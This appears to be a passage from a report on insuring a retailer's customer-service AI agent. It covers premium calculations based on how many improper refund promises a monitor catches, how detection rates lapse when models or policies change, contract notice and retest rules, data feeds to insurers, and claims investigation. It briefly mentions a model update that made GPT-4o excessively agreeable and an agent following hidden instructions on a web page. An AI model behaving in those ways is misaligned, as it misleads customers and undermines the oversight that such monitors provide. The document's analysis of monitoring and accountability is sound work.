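| 50%, the cost-weighted figure | $30,000 | $46,200 |
| 86%, the share of promises it catches | $8,400 | $12,900 |
| 95%, the vendor's claim | $3,000 | $4,600 |

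An insurer that accepts the vendor's claim would charge a premium of about $4,600. If the monitor prevents only half the loss, the premium should be about $46,000, ten times as much. At the lower premium, the insurer would lose around $26,500 a year on average after expenses. It might not find out for some time, because at 0.2 claims a year there is a 55% chance that three years pass without a claim. The first claim would then use up more than 30 years of premiums.

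An insurer might also underprice knowingly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which came before *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and has the same lead author, explains that insurers entering a new market often sell limited cover, wait for claims and then adjust their prices. Competition may push the first prices down, because each new customer brings data. A low premium for a monitored agent is therefore weak evidence that the insurer has checked the monitor.

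Convincing the insurer that the monitor prevents half the loss would save the retailer about $46,000 a year, but running the monitor costs $120,000 a year at one cent per conversation. Checking the detection rate by reading 47,000 unflagged conversations would take nearly 1,600 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $48,000, which is more than the first year's saving. Insurance alone gives the retailer little reason to buy a monitor or prove that it works. The rest of the benefit has to come from preventing losses the policy doesn't cover, such as small refunds and lost customers.

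### Pricing from a record of what the agent did

An insurer might learn more from the log of an agent's actions than from a test score. Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task based on the customer, the type of task, the assets at risk and this log. Their software sorts the actions into classes such as reading, sending a message, moving money and deleting. It scores each action on five points: how hard it is to undo, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the outcome is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. The first score multiplies the others, so an agent that only reads files adds nothing to the expected loss.

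Pricing this way reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 in a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, compared with charging every customer of a product the same price. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial companies by up to $55,000. As the low-risk customers left, the price rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest ones.

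The paper's own rules generate the losses that the method predicts, so the small error of $569 shows that the method can reproduce those rules, not that it can predict what an insurer would pay. The rules calculate each loss from the trace score, the customer's profile and the policy terms, all of which the pricing method also uses. The rules are probably sensible, since human experts who reviewed 300 labels accepted 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this review does not confirm the dollar amounts, and they offer their results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates to charge.

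The score did much less well on real behaviour. In 5,000 recorded runs of AI coding agents, it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.637), compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.676. A failed coding task also differs from an insured loss, because most failures only waste an hour of someone's time.

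These results may not apply to the retailer. Xu and colleagues found that a large number of risky actions often signals danger in coding, but that a customer-service agent may fail by doing too little, because its rules prevent it from acting. The retailer's most expensive failures are in what its agent writes, and a conversation with terrible financial advice may contain no action except sending a reply. Pricing from traces would therefore require scoring the agent's text, which brings back the problem of measuring what a monitor misses.

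In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, knowing each customer's average loss accurately was not enough to keep an insurer solvent. The insurer had to pay each period's claims and running costs from that period's premiums. With the heaviest charge for bad outcomes, the share of periods in which premiums covered these costs rose from 4.5% to 79.8%, though fewer customers bought cover at those prices.

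### What cyber insurance shows about discounts

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Neither figure is close to 95%. A 25% discount would lower the retailer's premium from $92,300 to $69,200, and a 40% discount would lower it to $55,400.

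A discount makes sense only if the safeguard reduces claims. Trout and colleagues look for evidence in loss ratios, meaning an insurer's claims and legal defence costs divided by its premiums. Trout gives 40% to 60% as a typical target. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios were more than 20% below the market's ratio. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to insurers choosing customers better and offering services that help them avoid losses.

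A gap between the lowest and highest loss ratios doesn't on its own show that some insurers are more skilled, because sorting equally skilled insurers by loss ratio would also produce a gap. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers each expect a ratio of 50%, and luck typically moves the result up or down by 20 percentage points. The best five would average about 26% and the worst five about 74%. That gap of nearly 50 points is close to the 53 points that Trout and colleagues report for 2019, though the amount of luck in this example is invented. It would be more informative to know whether the same insurers did best year after year, and whether they were the ones offering security services.

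Trout and colleagues make three further arguments. The first is that Beazley and Corvus, specialist insurers that combine cover with extensive security services, report similarly low loss ratios. This is better evidence because it starts with the services the insurers provide. But an insurer that provides security services may also attract careful customers, charge higher prices or cover less, any of which would lower its loss ratio without preventing attacks.

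They also take it as a sign that discipline paid off when it mattered most that the gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 to 74 points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. But the gap would also have grown if the surge had raised everyone's loss ratio by the same proportion. If loss ratios of 20% and 73% both rise by two-fifths, they become 28% and 102%, and the gap widens from 53 points to 74 without any change in relative performance.

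The third argument comes from a survey of German businesses. Over four years, losses at companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70%, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This argument is the most relevant because it concerns losses instead of insurers' profits. But companies choose whether to buy insurance, just as drivers chose whether to take a tracking device, so the insurers may be responsible for only part of the difference.

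Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers can improve security, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay a ransom. The evidence is consistent with good security services having a useful effect, but it includes no figure that an AI insurer could use directly to set a discount.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that AI insurers will repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Companies hide incidents to protect their reputations, so insurers lack data. Insurers' questionnaires may record that a company uses multi-factor login but not that the company forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. Most cyber insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. A company that improves its security then pays the same as before, so its premium gives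 it little reason to improve.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers that want better checks face pressure from brokers and customers to keep them light, since a customer can go to a competitor with a shorter form. Insurers also learn little from their own claims. The lawyers they send after an incident sometimes prevent anyone from recording which safeguards were in place, because the other side could use that record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to reduce their customers' legal exposure in similar ways without reducing the harm. They would rather have regulators require companies to report incidents and test their systems.

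Trout replies that an insurer that cannot price a safeguard can still refuse to cover anyone who lacks it, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor login. Even crude premiums rise with the size of a company's operations, so they discourage companies from deploying AI too widely, though they do little to prevent careless deployment. Trout also points out that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. He concedes that this record shows insurers can price the market as a whole but gives little evidence of whether they can price individual customers.

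In a shorter version, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that a lack of loss data does not necessarily prevent insurers from pricing a risk. By the 1970s nuclear insurers had seen very few accidents, yet their estimate of one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. AI systems are also far cheaper than reactors to test until they fail. Trout says he completed this research before joining AIUC and that the company did not fund it.

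The nuclear example is less encouraging for a retailer than for a leading AI developer. Nuclear insurers cover a few very expensive plants and employ engineers to inspect them. On the retailer's $46,000 policy, the insurer has about $11,500 for all its expenses, including the broker's commission. That might pay for a few hundred seeded tests, but not for months of conversation review. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. His theory predicts much smaller safety improvements for small, frequent product failures than for catastrophes, and he mainly proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover.

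For companies like the retailer, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction is therefore more plausible for now. That could change if testing became cheap enough for a small premium to cover, or if one test served many customers of the same vendor. Trout and colleagues describe how cyber insurers made small policies cheaper to assess when they began to scan customers' systems automatically and get security data from cloud companies.

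Both sides want better incident reporting, and medicine offers an example of how pooled claims can help. When malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the profession began studying confidential claims together to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances may have contributed to the fall, but insurers had evidence from actual claims about which precautions to reward.

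### Why accumulation risk limits the discount

So far the retailer's claims have been independent of other policyholders' claims. Accumulation risk is the chance that a single cause leads to losses for many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but not a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

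A single event could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing these systems run on. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it about a week later. If a similar update made customer-service agents more willing to promise refunds, every retailer using that model would have the problem on the same day. A court ruling that made companies liable for more of what their agents say would also affect many policyholders.

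Many developers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first one fails. This protects against an outage, but a monitor tuned to the first model's mistakes may do worse on the second's.

Adding customers doesn't protect an insurer from a shared failure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers whose monitors each halve the ordinary loss. Luck typically moves one retailer's yearly claims by about $67,000, but it moves the average across all 1,000 by only about $2,100. Now add a 1% chance each year that a faulty model update costs every retailer another $500,000. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variation that remains however many customers the insurer has, and here it comes to:

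√(0.01 × 0.99) × $500,000 ≈ $50,000 per retailer

The faulty update adds only $5,000 a year to each retailer's expected loss, but the insurer has to be able to pay $500 million at once. If investors want an extra 5% a year for keeping $500,000 per retailer at risk, that costs another $25,000. The insurer must therefore add $30,000 per retailer before expenses. If the monitor doesn't catch the errors that the update causes, this charge is the same with or without it:

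| | No monitor | Monitor prevents 50% | Monitor prevents 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected loss | $60,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Charge for the shared failure | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Premium | $138,500 | $92,300 | $50,800 |
| Discount | None | 33% | 63% |

A monitor that halves ordinary losses now lowers the premium by a third. Even one that actually prevented 95% of those losses would lower it by only 63%.

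The formula from Trout and colleagues multiplies the expected loss by the accumulation surcharge instead of adding the two, so it would give a different answer. A surcharge of 50% turns $60,000 into $90,000 without the monitor and $30,000 into $45,000 with it, so the discount stays at 50%. That discount is right only if the monitor also prevents half of the shared losses. If it prevents none of them, the insurer charges about $69,200 when it needs $92,300.

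The retailer could earn back some of the discount by showing that its monitor would still work when the agent's model fails. A monitor from another supplier would have a better chance of catching the bad replies than one built on the agent's model, which might go wrong in the same update. Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, in which engineers introduce faults to see how a system responds. In a test environment, the auditor could replace the agent with a version that promises refunds freely, then count how many promises the monitor blocks. If the monitor also prevented half of the shared loss, the charge would fall to $15,000 and the discount would return to 50%.

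However, an insurer that gives discounts for using one popular monitor can create a new shared point of failure. If all 1,000 retailers buy the monitor that earns the largest discount, a faulty update to it leaves them all unprotected at the same time. The insurer should therefore track which models and monitors its customers use, and limit its total coverage for customers who rely on the same one.

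Insurers currently avoid most of this problem by keeping limits low and excluding failures that start with a model provider. With such an exclusion, the retailer's premium could return to about $46,000, but the retailer would itself bear the cost of a faulty update. The insurer and the retailer might also disagree about whether a bad reply came from the provider's update or the retailer's instructions. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers cannot enforce these exclusions without logs that trace an error to its source.

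## Keeping the evidence valid after the contract is signed

An insurer that charges the retailer $46,200 a year assumes that the monitor will keep preventing half the losses until the coverage ends. But the evidence comes from a few weeks of traffic with one combination of agent, monitor, refund policy and customers. If any of these changes, the monitor may no longer prevent half the losses.

### How a detection rate expires

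Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 June. It updates its website but forgets to send the new policy to the vendor. The agent keeps promising refunds for purchases made 45 days ago, about 2,000 times a month, and the monitor lets these replies through because the old policy allowed them. Improper promises rise from 1,400 to 3,400 a month. The monitor still catches 1,200, so its detection rate drops from 86% to 35%, even though neither the agent nor the monitor has changed.

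Changes in what customers ask about can also make a figure out of date. If a sofa sale doubles the number of improper promises that come with bad financial advice, from 300 to 600, the detection rate falls to 78%. The monitor still catches each kind of promise at the same rate as before, but a larger share of the promises are now the kind it is worse at catching.

The vendor may make changes without the retailer knowing. A new model may word its promises in ways the monitor has never processed, or the vendor may give the agent a tool for issuing store credit that the monitor doesn't check.

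Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the conditions they depend on no longer hold, and they propose checking more often the things that change faster. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year and review a new model when it is released, while software monitors settings and behaviour continuously. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval. But Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new audit, so the retailer, the vendor and the insurer will have to decide this for themselves.

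### Writing the validity conditions

The retailer's claim already lapses if anyone changes the agent's model, its instructions or the refund policy, and it stays lapsed until the reviewers repeat the test. Taken literally, this is unworkable, because the vendor may edit the instructions every week and each full test costs about $48,000. The contract needs cheaper tests for most changes, and deadlines for reporting changes.

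There is a useful model in US government procurement. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft clause for contracts in which a language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list its deadlines:

- 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing a model or a supplier
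- seven days' notice after identifying a change that weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful
- immediate notice of an emergency change
- 72 hours' notice after learning that a supplier has not complied

A notice of change must also explain the drawbacks, how the contractor evaluated the change and how it could reverse it. The three parties could adapt these rules as follows:

| Change | Who gives notice | Retest | Until the retest |
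|---|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | Vendor, 30 days ahead | Replay old questions through the new model | The old model stays in service |
| New instructions or tools for the agent | Vendor, 7 days ahead | The same replay if they affect refunds or credit | The old settings stay in service |
| New monitor version or threshold | Vendor, 30 days ahead | Run it on conversations that reviewers have already judged | The old version stays in service |
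| New refund policy | Retailer, 30 days ahead | Seeded cases for each rule that changed | Staff approve every refund promise |
| A sharp shift in what customers ask | Whoever notices, within 7 days | A new random sample | Cover continues, but the price rises after 30 days |
| Monitor stops working | Vendor, immediately | Seeded cases once it is running again | The agent stops discussing refunds and credit |

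The replay in the first row is necessary because the auditor's existing seeded cases imitate the old model's wording. The monitor might flag 190 of those 200 cases and still miss most of the improper promises the new model writes. The auditor should ask the new model, in a test environment, the questions that led to the known misses and to April's 1,200 flagged promises. Reading 1,200 replies takes about 40 hours and costs $1,200. If 200 of the replies contain an improper promise, those 200 become the new seeded cases.

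The parties might agree that the monitor passes if it flags at least 180 of the 200. If it still catches 95% of such promises, it will fail by chance about once in 1,000 tests. If the rate has dropped to 85%, it will fail about 97% of the time. A drop to 90% would go unnoticed slightly more than half the time, so the full random sample is still worth repeating when the contract comes up for renewal.

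This plan requires both models to be available at the same time. An earlier version of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called for contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide the successor alongside the old model for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.

If the old model can't stay in service, perhaps because its provider has withdrawn it, the insurer could charge the price for an unmonitored agent until the retest. This would cost the retailer about $3,800 more per month. Suspending cover would be harsher, since an update that nobody told the retailer about could leave it uninsured. It seems fairer to suspend cover only if the retailer knew the monitor was off and left the agent answering questions about refunds. If the vendor caused the delay, the contract can make the vendor pay the extra premium.

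### Data that could arrive every day

Notice periods deal with changes that somebody plans or notices. They do nothing about a filter that an engineer switches off by mistake. For this, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers receive a regular stream of data about each policyholder's system. Some of the items on their list would be useful for the retailer:

| Data | What the insurer could notice | What it still would not know |
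|---|---|---|
| Model version | A replacement that nobody announced | Whether the monitor works with the new model |
| Filters on or off | An outage | How much the filters miss when they are on |
| Share of requests blocked | A sudden change in the agent or the monitor | Which of the two changed |
| High-impact tool calls, such as refunds | An agent that pays out more than usual | What the agent promises in text |
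| Human approvals | An approval step that no longer triggers | Whether the approver read the conversation |
| Topics, as totals | A shift from order tracking to financial advice | Whether the advice was sound |

The block rate is useful but limited evidence that a monitor is still running. The retailer's monitor flags about 100 conversations a day, and that number typically varies by about 10 by chance. If somebody switched the monitor off at noon, that day's count would be near 50, and software could raise an alarm that evening.

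A smaller failure would take longer to notice. If a new model's wording cut the number of promises caught from 1,200 to 840 a month, weekly flags would fall from about 700 to 616. If traffic were otherwise steady, chance alone would produce a fall that large less than once in 1,000 weeks. But when the retailer forgot to send its new refund policy, the monitor kept flagging 3,000 conversations a month, so the insurer would have seen no change in flags while the detection rate fell to 35%.

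Insurers also use "monitoring" to mean other things. Testudo sells cover for generative AI liability and offers "active liability monitoring", which according to S&P Global scans US lawsuits to find where the risk is coming from. That may help Testudo set prices, but it wouldn't reveal that the retailer's monitor was off.

### From frequent audits to data from model providers

Trout and colleagues expect AI insurance to reach continuous data in two stages. At first, insurers would rely on frequent audits against a standard that changes as fast as the technology. An auditor would examine the company, give it time to fix any problems, and then return. A company that fixed them would keep its terms, while one that didn't could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. These audits would be slow and expensive, but insurers would learn which safeguards reduce claims and which tests predict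 them.

In the second stage, model providers and cloud companies would supply much of the data, since they already hold it. Companies could see the same data on a dashboard and fix problems themselves. Audits would continue for complex or dangerous systems, but a small company might need to do little more than allow its data to be shared.

A model provider knows whether its own filters are on and how often they block a request, but it can't necessarily see the vendor's separate monitor. The retailer's chat platform could fill this gap in the plan by reporting how many replies arrived with a valid attestation. The provider may also have an interest in the outcome of a dispute, because its data could show that its own model was at fault.

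**Privacy** is another difficulty. GSA's draft requires "eyes off" handling, which Letson and colleagues describe as technical controls that prevent staff from viewing government data, and logs that track activity without capturing the data itself. Under these terms, a vendor could show that its monitor checked every conversation, but its staff couldn't read any to find out what the monitor missed. The agency would have to do that because it owns the data. The retailer could divide the work similarly, giving the insurer only daily totals and letting the auditor read a sample of conversations. Even totals can be sensitive, since a rise in questions about an unannounced product could reveal the retailer's plans.

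**Cost** is a problem mainly for small policies. Paying someone $30 an hour to review the retailer's data for an hour a week would use $1,560 of the insurer's $11,500 annual expense budget. Automatic alarms would be cheaper, but someone still has to answer them. Trout and colleagues think early customers will accept heavy audits in return for cover and a sign that others can trust them. This is more plausible for a company buying $50 million of cover than for this retailer.

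**The insurer's own position** may also get worse. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts and "known issues" that were visible in the data. Suppose the data show that the monitor stopped on 3 June, the insurer accepts July's premium without comment, and the agent misleads a customer on 10 July. If the insurer refuses to pay because the monitor was off, the retailer will argue that the insurer knew. An insurer that knows about a breach and carries on as normal can lose the right to rely on that breach, which lawyers call waiver. It is less clear whether an insurer "knows" about a number on a dashboard that nobody opened.

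An insurer might therefore prefer to receive less data, which would defeat the purpose of sharing it. A better solution is to agree on a short list of alarms, such as an hour without any checks, and on who must respond to each. An independent firm could hold the rest of the data and open it only for an audit or a claim.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

In the best-known dispute over a false statement about a safeguard, the insurer learned the facts only after the loss. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in early 2022. Hackers had attacked ICS with ransomware in December 2020, using an administrator's username and password. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), citing the complaint, reports that ICS disclosed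 that attack and said it had since improved its security.

The application included questions about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), the chief executive signed both the application and a separate statement about MFA. Reed Smith (2022) reports that ICS allegedly stated that it required MFA for email, remote network access, and access to its servers and other equipment, and that Travelers issued a $1 million policy. The policy took effect on 4 April. In May, attackers reached a server that MFA did not protect. Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall.

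Travelers sued on 6 July, asking a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as though it had never existed. The two companies ended the case with a joint agreement, filed on 26 August, that the policy was "null and void, from its inception", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported from the court papers. ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, and each side paid its own costs.

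Because ICS agreed to this, the court never had to decide whether the statement was false or how serious an error must be. Reed Smith's *Recent developments in cyber insurance and where uncertainty lurks* (2023) calls this the first attempt to rescind a policy over MFA, and suggests that policyholders whose applications contain errors may still have defences. The case therefore shows that insurers may try to rescind a policy, but it is weak evidence of how courts would rule.

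ICS did have MFA, but apparently not where it mattered. A company could make the same mistake by answering "yes" to "Do you monitor your AI system's outputs?" when its monitor reads only English chats, or records bad replies without blocking them. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes through honest misunderstanding. The retailer should write that an auditor estimated a detection rate of 86% for improper refund promises in April 2027, with an interval from 62% to 98%. It should attach the auditor's report rather than copy the vendor's 95% onto the form.

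An accurate application protects the retailer only against a claim of misrepresentation, which concerns statements made before the policy begins. The policy may also contain a warranty, a promise about what the policyholder will keep doing, such as running the monitor on every conversation. A retailer whose application was accurate in March could still break the warranty in June. Browne Jacobson thinks monitoring data could let insurers write warranties with measurable limits, which would at least make a breach easier to prove.

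The penalty depends heavily on the law that governs the policy. In Illinois, an insurer may be able to rescind over an innocent misstatement if it was material. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 is gentler to businesses that make honest mistakes. If the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it may reduce a claim in the same proportion. Suppose the retailer carelessly repeated the 95% figure and paid $4,600 for cover that should have cost $46,200. On a $150,000 claim it would receive:

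$150,000 × 4,600 ÷ 46,200 ≈ $15,000

Under the same Act, breaking a warranty generally suspends cover only until the policyholder fixes the breach. After a deliberate or reckless misstatement, the insurer can still refuse every claim and keep the premium.

Travelers avoided paying by rescinding the policy after the attack, but a check in April might have led ICS to protect the server beforehand.

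### What contracts and policies required in 2026

GSA's draft is one of the few public contract texts that mention monitoring an AI system. Contractors would have to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under principles such as truthfulness and political neutrality, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). They would also have to evaluate its outputs regularly against verified facts. However, Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes an exception for "Data Outputs", meaning the answers the system produces under the contract. A contractor could therefore comply by testing the model on its own questions, without checking the answers the model gave the agency.

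The government's right to test is more valuable. The March version of GSA's clause let agencies run automated tests on the live system at any time, keep the tests secret, and suspend the system until the contractor fixed any problems. Letson and colleagues report that the June revision kept the testing right. The retailer could ask its vendor for the same terms, so that the contract would allow unannounced seeded tests. These terms are not yet standard in government contracts, though. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents the clause as a draft for comment, ahead of any formal rule.

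So far, insurers have used policy wordings more to exclude AI than to specify how companies must monitor it. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, sets out a specimen exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, including deficient AI procedures or training and promises allegedly made by a chatbot. A retailer with this exclusion would have no cover under that part of its policy for an improper refund promise, however good its monitor was. The exclusion also applies to the company's statements about its use of AI, so a claim that it had exaggerated its monitoring would probably not be covered either.

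Hopkins also suggests questions for the application form, including who will check the AI's output and what qualifications they have, but not how many errors they catch. One interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* is starting to see insurers look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, and for logging and auditing of AI outputs. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe endorsements that restore cover for AI under specific conditions. None of these sources mentions a minimum detection rate.

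Requirements may also be harder to spot than an exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* warns that insurers can narrow cover through definitions and application questions, and that policyholders may discover this only when they claim. The insurer Chubb advises brokers to ask which controls insurers expect and whether these are "implicit conditions of cover". The retailer should get the answer in writing.

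### What a claims adjuster needs after an incident

Suppose that on 12 June the agent tells a customer she can return a dining table she bought 45 days ago, and that the refund will cover the payments on a new sofa. The retailer refuses the refund, she falls behind on the payments, and she sues. A claims adjuster has to find out what went wrong and whether the policy covers it. The log and some experiments could point to several causes:

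| What the adjuster finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent and monitor still had the old refund policy | The retailer's error |
| Both had the new policy, but the model repeats the promise without the vendor's instructions | A model failure |
| The model makes the promise often only with the vendor's instructions | The vendor's configuration |
| The monitor had the new policy and scored the reply 0.64 | The monitor missed it |
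| The monitor scored it 0.82, but the customer received it | The block failed |
| There is no score | The monitor did not run, or the log is incomplete |

To separate the second cause from the third, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the underlying model without the software around it. The adjuster should do this many times because a model's answers vary. If the model makes the promise in 3 of 100 runs alone and in 40 of 100 with the vendor's instructions, those instructions are the more likely cause. The adjuster should also check which documents the agent retrieved and whether anyone had trained the model further on faulty data. If the agent read a web page containing hidden instructions, that page may since have changed, so the log should include a copy of the page as the agent read it.

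Crowell & Moring explain that the draft GSA clause divides responsibility among a model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that sets its instructions and guardrails, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Naming a company for each role before signing would tell the adjuster whom to ask for records, but the retailer might still be held responsible. Chubb warns that an organisation may be treated as responsible for a harmful output because it authorised the system and relied on it, even where the AI vendor contributed to the failure.

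An insurer also needs this evidence to use an exclusion for faults in an upstream model, because it generally has to prove that the exclusion applies. If nobody recorded the model version, the instructions or the retrieved documents, the insurer can't show that the fault was more likely in the model than with the retailer or the vendor. Trout and colleagues therefore call such an exclusion "effectively unenforceable" unless insurers require the necessary logs in advance. They expect few claims to justify the full investigation. A $150,000 lawsuit might, but a disputed $400 refund would not.

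Even when the logs are complete, the policy needs careful wording. Almost every monitor failure begins with a mistake elsewhere, often in the model, that produces a bad reply the monitor fails to stop. An insurer could therefore read a broad exclusion for model faults as removing cover for the losses the monitor was supposed to prevent. The policy should state whether the exclusion still applies when the monitor would have blocked the reply had it worked as described.

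The parties also have to preserve what they would need to investigate a claim. GSA's March draft would require contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but a customer may sue much later than that. Even if the vendor keeps the logs longer, the provider may have retired the model by then, and the adjuster could no longer replay the conversation. The retailer's contract should require the vendor to arrange access to the retired model or, if the provider refuses, to run the replays before the model becomes unavailable.
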